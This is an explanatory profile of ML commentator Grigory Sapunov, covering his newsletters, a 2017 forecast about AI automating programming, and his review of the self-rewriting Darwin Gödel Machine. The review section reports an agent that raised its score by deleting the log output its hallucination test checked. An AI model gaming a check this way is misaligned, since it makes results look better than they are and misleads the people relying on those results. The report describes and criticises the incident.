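Sapunov became a Google Developer Expert in machine learning in 2020 or earlier, since his Heisenbug biography from that year lists the title. The programme is for developers who know Google's technologies well and teach them to others. Google describes them as "not Google employees, but independent professionals".

A candidate needs a referral from an existing expert or a Google employee. According to Google's *GDE Program Application Guide*, the candidate then has two interviews, one with a member of the expert community and one with a Google employee about the product. Members get early access to some products and a place in Google's public directory.

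The title is good evidence that Sapunov knows Google's machine learning tools and spends time explaining them. It has little bearing on the quality of his research, which isn't assessed in the interviews.

### Gonzo ML

Sapunov writes Russian-language reviews of machine learning papers on a Telegram channel called "gonzo-обзоры ML статей", or "gonzo reviews of ML papers". In gonzo journalism, the writer's own reactions are part of the story. His English newsletter, Gonzo ML, was about four years old in late November 2026 and had 122 issues, according to the *Gonzo ML* page on Reletter, a newsletter directory. That averages about one issue every 12 days, although he posted nothing for roughly six months before November 2026.

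The newsletter's 2025 archive includes reviews of a system that learns from internet video to control robots, a Google model of dolphin sounds and a paper on how language models use their layers. It also has a post about books on neutrinos.

Sapunov's *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a review from 1 June 2025, describes a program that rewrites itself to get better at programming. Jenny Zhang and colleagues designed it, and their paper later appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools such as a file editor. The agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to make it, while the language model stays the same.

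The system then tests the new agent and adds it to an archive if it works. It picks parents for the next round from the whole archive, favouring agents that score well and those with few offspring.

Sapunov explains the design largely by comparison. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original, theoretical Gödel machine could change its code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are mostly infeasible for complex AI systems, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead. Google's AlphaEvolve also evolves code, but mainly to solve problems that users give it, whereas this system changes its own code. The archive is important because a change that lowers the score today may make a better one possible later. A system that always built on its newest version could miss that later improvement.

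The agent's success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on part of SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. It improved much less when the researchers removed either the self-modification or the archive. Among other things, the system gave itself more precise file editing and learned to make several attempts at a problem.

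Sapunov's main criticism is that the paper has no error bars or significance tests, even though language models give different results from run to run. The Polyglot scores suggest he is right. The gain was 24 points on a subset of 50 tasks but only 16.5 on the full benchmark, and luck can produce such a gap when a system keeps the best scorer out of many. He also objects to the cost. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and $22,000, compared with about $15 for a related system, the Gödel Agent, though he notes that the tasks differed.

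He praises the researchers for reporting an embarrassing failure. An agent that was supposed to stop making things up improved its score by removing the log output that the test relied on. Sapunov sees this as a reminder of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes the target.

Because the improvements also helped other language models and worked in other programming languages, Sapunov suggests that the system is learning "fundamental principles of agent design". This goes further than the evidence. The transfer shows that the changes weren't tailored to one model, but they could still be ordinary good engineering, since a better file editor would help almost any model.

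Sapunov's overall verdict, "a compelling proof-of-concept", is still less enthusiastic than the developers' own. Sakana AI, the Japanese company involved, wrote in its announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that such systems had the potential to overtake hand-designed AI "soon". Sapunov noted that this one still trailed some closed commercial systems on SWE-bench.

Later work has addressed the weakness he stressed, the dependence on fixed tests. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine of July 2026, the agents and the AI evaluators that judge them improve together, with reliable outside checks on both. Its graders were 9% more accurate, and a panel of AI judges accepted its scientific papers nearly twice as often, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026). The grader result is more convincing because the researchers checked it against known correct answers.

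### ArXivIQ

The day after that review, Sapunov launched a second newsletter, ArXivIQ, in which AI agents do most of the reviewing. He had more papers to read than he had time for. Sapunov (2025) wrote that arXiv, the website where most machine learning researchers post their papers, had broken its monthly record for submissions the previous autumn. He couldn't keep up by writing reviews entirely by hand, as he did in Gonzo ML, and automatic digests were too general and sometimes wrong.

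Sapunov chooses the papers, usually one per post. He looks for a new method, a surprising negative result or an important benchmark, and for signs of care such as published code. One agent then extracts the interesting information, a "skeptic" agent looks for faults such as missing comparisons, and a third outlines the methods, results and limitations. Sapunov spot-checks the output before publishing it and sometimes adds his own remarks. He planned to cover one paper every weekday, with a free summary of up to 250 words, a longer analysis for members and a public list of corrections.

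Spot checks are the weak point because they catch only some errors. Sapunov wrote that he had "mostly solved" the problem of models making things up, but he gave no error rate. The skeptic agent can detect that a paper lacks a comparison, but it can't determine from the text alone whether the authors ran their experiments.

That problem has become more serious as AI has made papers easier to write. ArXiv's rejection rate has risen since 2023, when ChatGPT came into wide use, according to figures its founder, Paul Ginsparg, shared with Data & Society, a research institute. Sapunov's choice of papers is therefore probably more useful to readers than the automatic summaries, which they can now easily get from a language model.

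### The 2017 forecast

In March 2017 Sapunov argued in the Russian edition of *Forbes* that AI would automate the work of the people who build it. Lists of threatened jobs at the time usually included drivers, call-centre staff, salespeople and lawyers, but not programmers. Sapunov recalled in November 2026 that he had expected data scientists' work to be automated first and programmers' work next.

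Sapunov argued that software was already taking over two of data scientists' main tasks, preparing data and tuning a model's settings, and could design neural networks as good as those people designed. He expected programmers' dull work to be automated first, such as connecting systems, building screens for editing database records and making websites from templates. He thought software work would be easier for AI than driving or other physical work because software is AI's native environment.

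Others shared his view of where machine learning was going. An outlook for 2017 from HSE University cited studies in which one neural network largely set up another. But the order in which technical work would be automated was open to dispute. Mcafee (2017), in *Soon, The Only Tech Jobs Will Be Design Or Data*, expected automation to take over web programming and leave data science as one of the few technical jobs.

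In November 2026 Sapunov wrote that his forecast had come true, "give or take a few years on the timeline". The evidence for this is strong when it comes to writing code, and some of it comes from Intento, whose programmers had stopped writing code by hand. One example from his 2017 article also came true almost exactly. He had described connecting an app to a translation API as a tedious job that nobody should do by hand, and in spring 2025 he had AI write Intento's translation server, which makes that connection.

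He was less accurate in predicting that AI would take over the dull work first. In 2025, models could write that whole server but failed at small bug fixes in Intento's older platform, which is probably duller work.

Writing code is also only part of a programmer's job. SWEBOK, a standard guide to software engineering, divides the field into 18 areas of knowledge, and writing code falls mainly under one, "construction". The others include requirements, testing, maintenance and security, as A. A. Mitsyuk explained for HSE's computer science faculty in *How is the adoption of AI changing software engineering?* (2026). The list doesn't show how much time each area takes, and AI agents now do some of the other work too, but a company can automate nearly all its coding and still need engineers.

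Other Russian practitioners describe much the same change. Rafael Tonakanyan, a director at the software company SberWorks, told *Vedomosti* (2026) that the developer is becoming "a manager over the AI agent". According to CNews' *Maxim Kachurin, Flexbe* (2026), developers are now responsible for the agent's context as well as the code, as Sapunov also learned from Intento's old platform. Anton Ubogov, a manager at Sberbank, assumes in *What really slows teams down when an AI agent writes 80–90% of the code* (2026) that coding is no longer the main bottleneck.

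There is little evidence that AI changed data scientists' work before programmers' work, and Mcafee's claim of the opposite order is no better supported. Sapunov's verdict doesn't compare the two professions. In his own work, AI completed a machine learning project in January 2025, more than a year before it took over most of the programming at Intento, but that's probably because the project was small and new, rather than because of the profession. The same coding agents can write a data analysis or a business application, so both jobs have been changing at about the same time.

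### AI agents, general intelligence and risk

Sapunov's opinions about AI agents come mostly from using them. In November 2026 he dated the turning point to the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, when models first completed whole projects for him. He suspects this was when the models improved, "not the moment I got brave". He is probably right, since he had been trying to get models to write his code since the earliest usable versions and had never ended up with anything finished.

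In March 2026 he helped make Grumbulus, a browser game in which the player is a storm cloud attacking a city. Claude wrote all of the roughly 15,000 lines of code, along with the music and art, in about two evenings. Sapunov played the game, reported what was wrong and tried again a few minutes later. He advises others to describe what is wrong rather than how to fix it.

The advice suits a game, where any player can see most of the faults, but is less useful for something like Intento's platform, where they can be hard to see.

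He also wrote in November 2026 that "translation is a solved problem". He admitted he was advertising Intento, but the company had found many errors in uncustomised systems in its own 2025 benchmark. Sapunov seems to mean that the technology is now good enough, and that the remaining work is fitting it to each company.

His clearest statements on self-improving AI are in the June 2025 review. He wrote that the Darwin Gödel Machine brought AI "a tangible step closer" to systems that build on their own discoveries, and that such systems could speed up AI research. He had once given a talk on using AI to generate better AI. He also recommended an argument by Google DeepMind researchers that superhuman AI will need open-ended exploration, meaning a search that keeps producing new things without a fixed goal, but he didn't say when he expected such an AI.

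In the same review, Sapunov calls safety and interpretability "paramount concerns" for programs that keep rewriting themselves, because they may become too complicated for people to understand. In these reviews and posts, he takes no position on when artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human mental work) will arrive, or on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

Sapunov took an AI safety course, and the newsletters he recommends include one by Jan Leike, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, and one by François Chollet, a researcher who has long doubted that larger language models alone would lead to general intelligence. These choices show an interest in the subject but don't establish his views on it.

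### Standing among Russian-speaking practitioners

Sapunov's speaking invitations are the best evidence of his standing. Heisenbug, a software testing conference, invited him as an expert in 2020, and in November 2026 he posted about appearing on "Think Like a Scientist", a podcast from the Russian popular science project PostNauka. He and the host, Ivar Maksutov, discussed in Russian how AI agents are changing software engineering. Sapunov then published a list of related books in English. Both invitations came from outside machine learning research, which suggests that organisers value his ability to explain the field.

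His English newsletter gets much less visible attention. Of the 12 posts from May to October 2025, 11 had five likes or fewer. The exception, with 39, was a review of Tversky neural networks, which compare things using a psychological theory of similarity. Likes are a poor measure of readership, because many people read newsletters by email and never click like.
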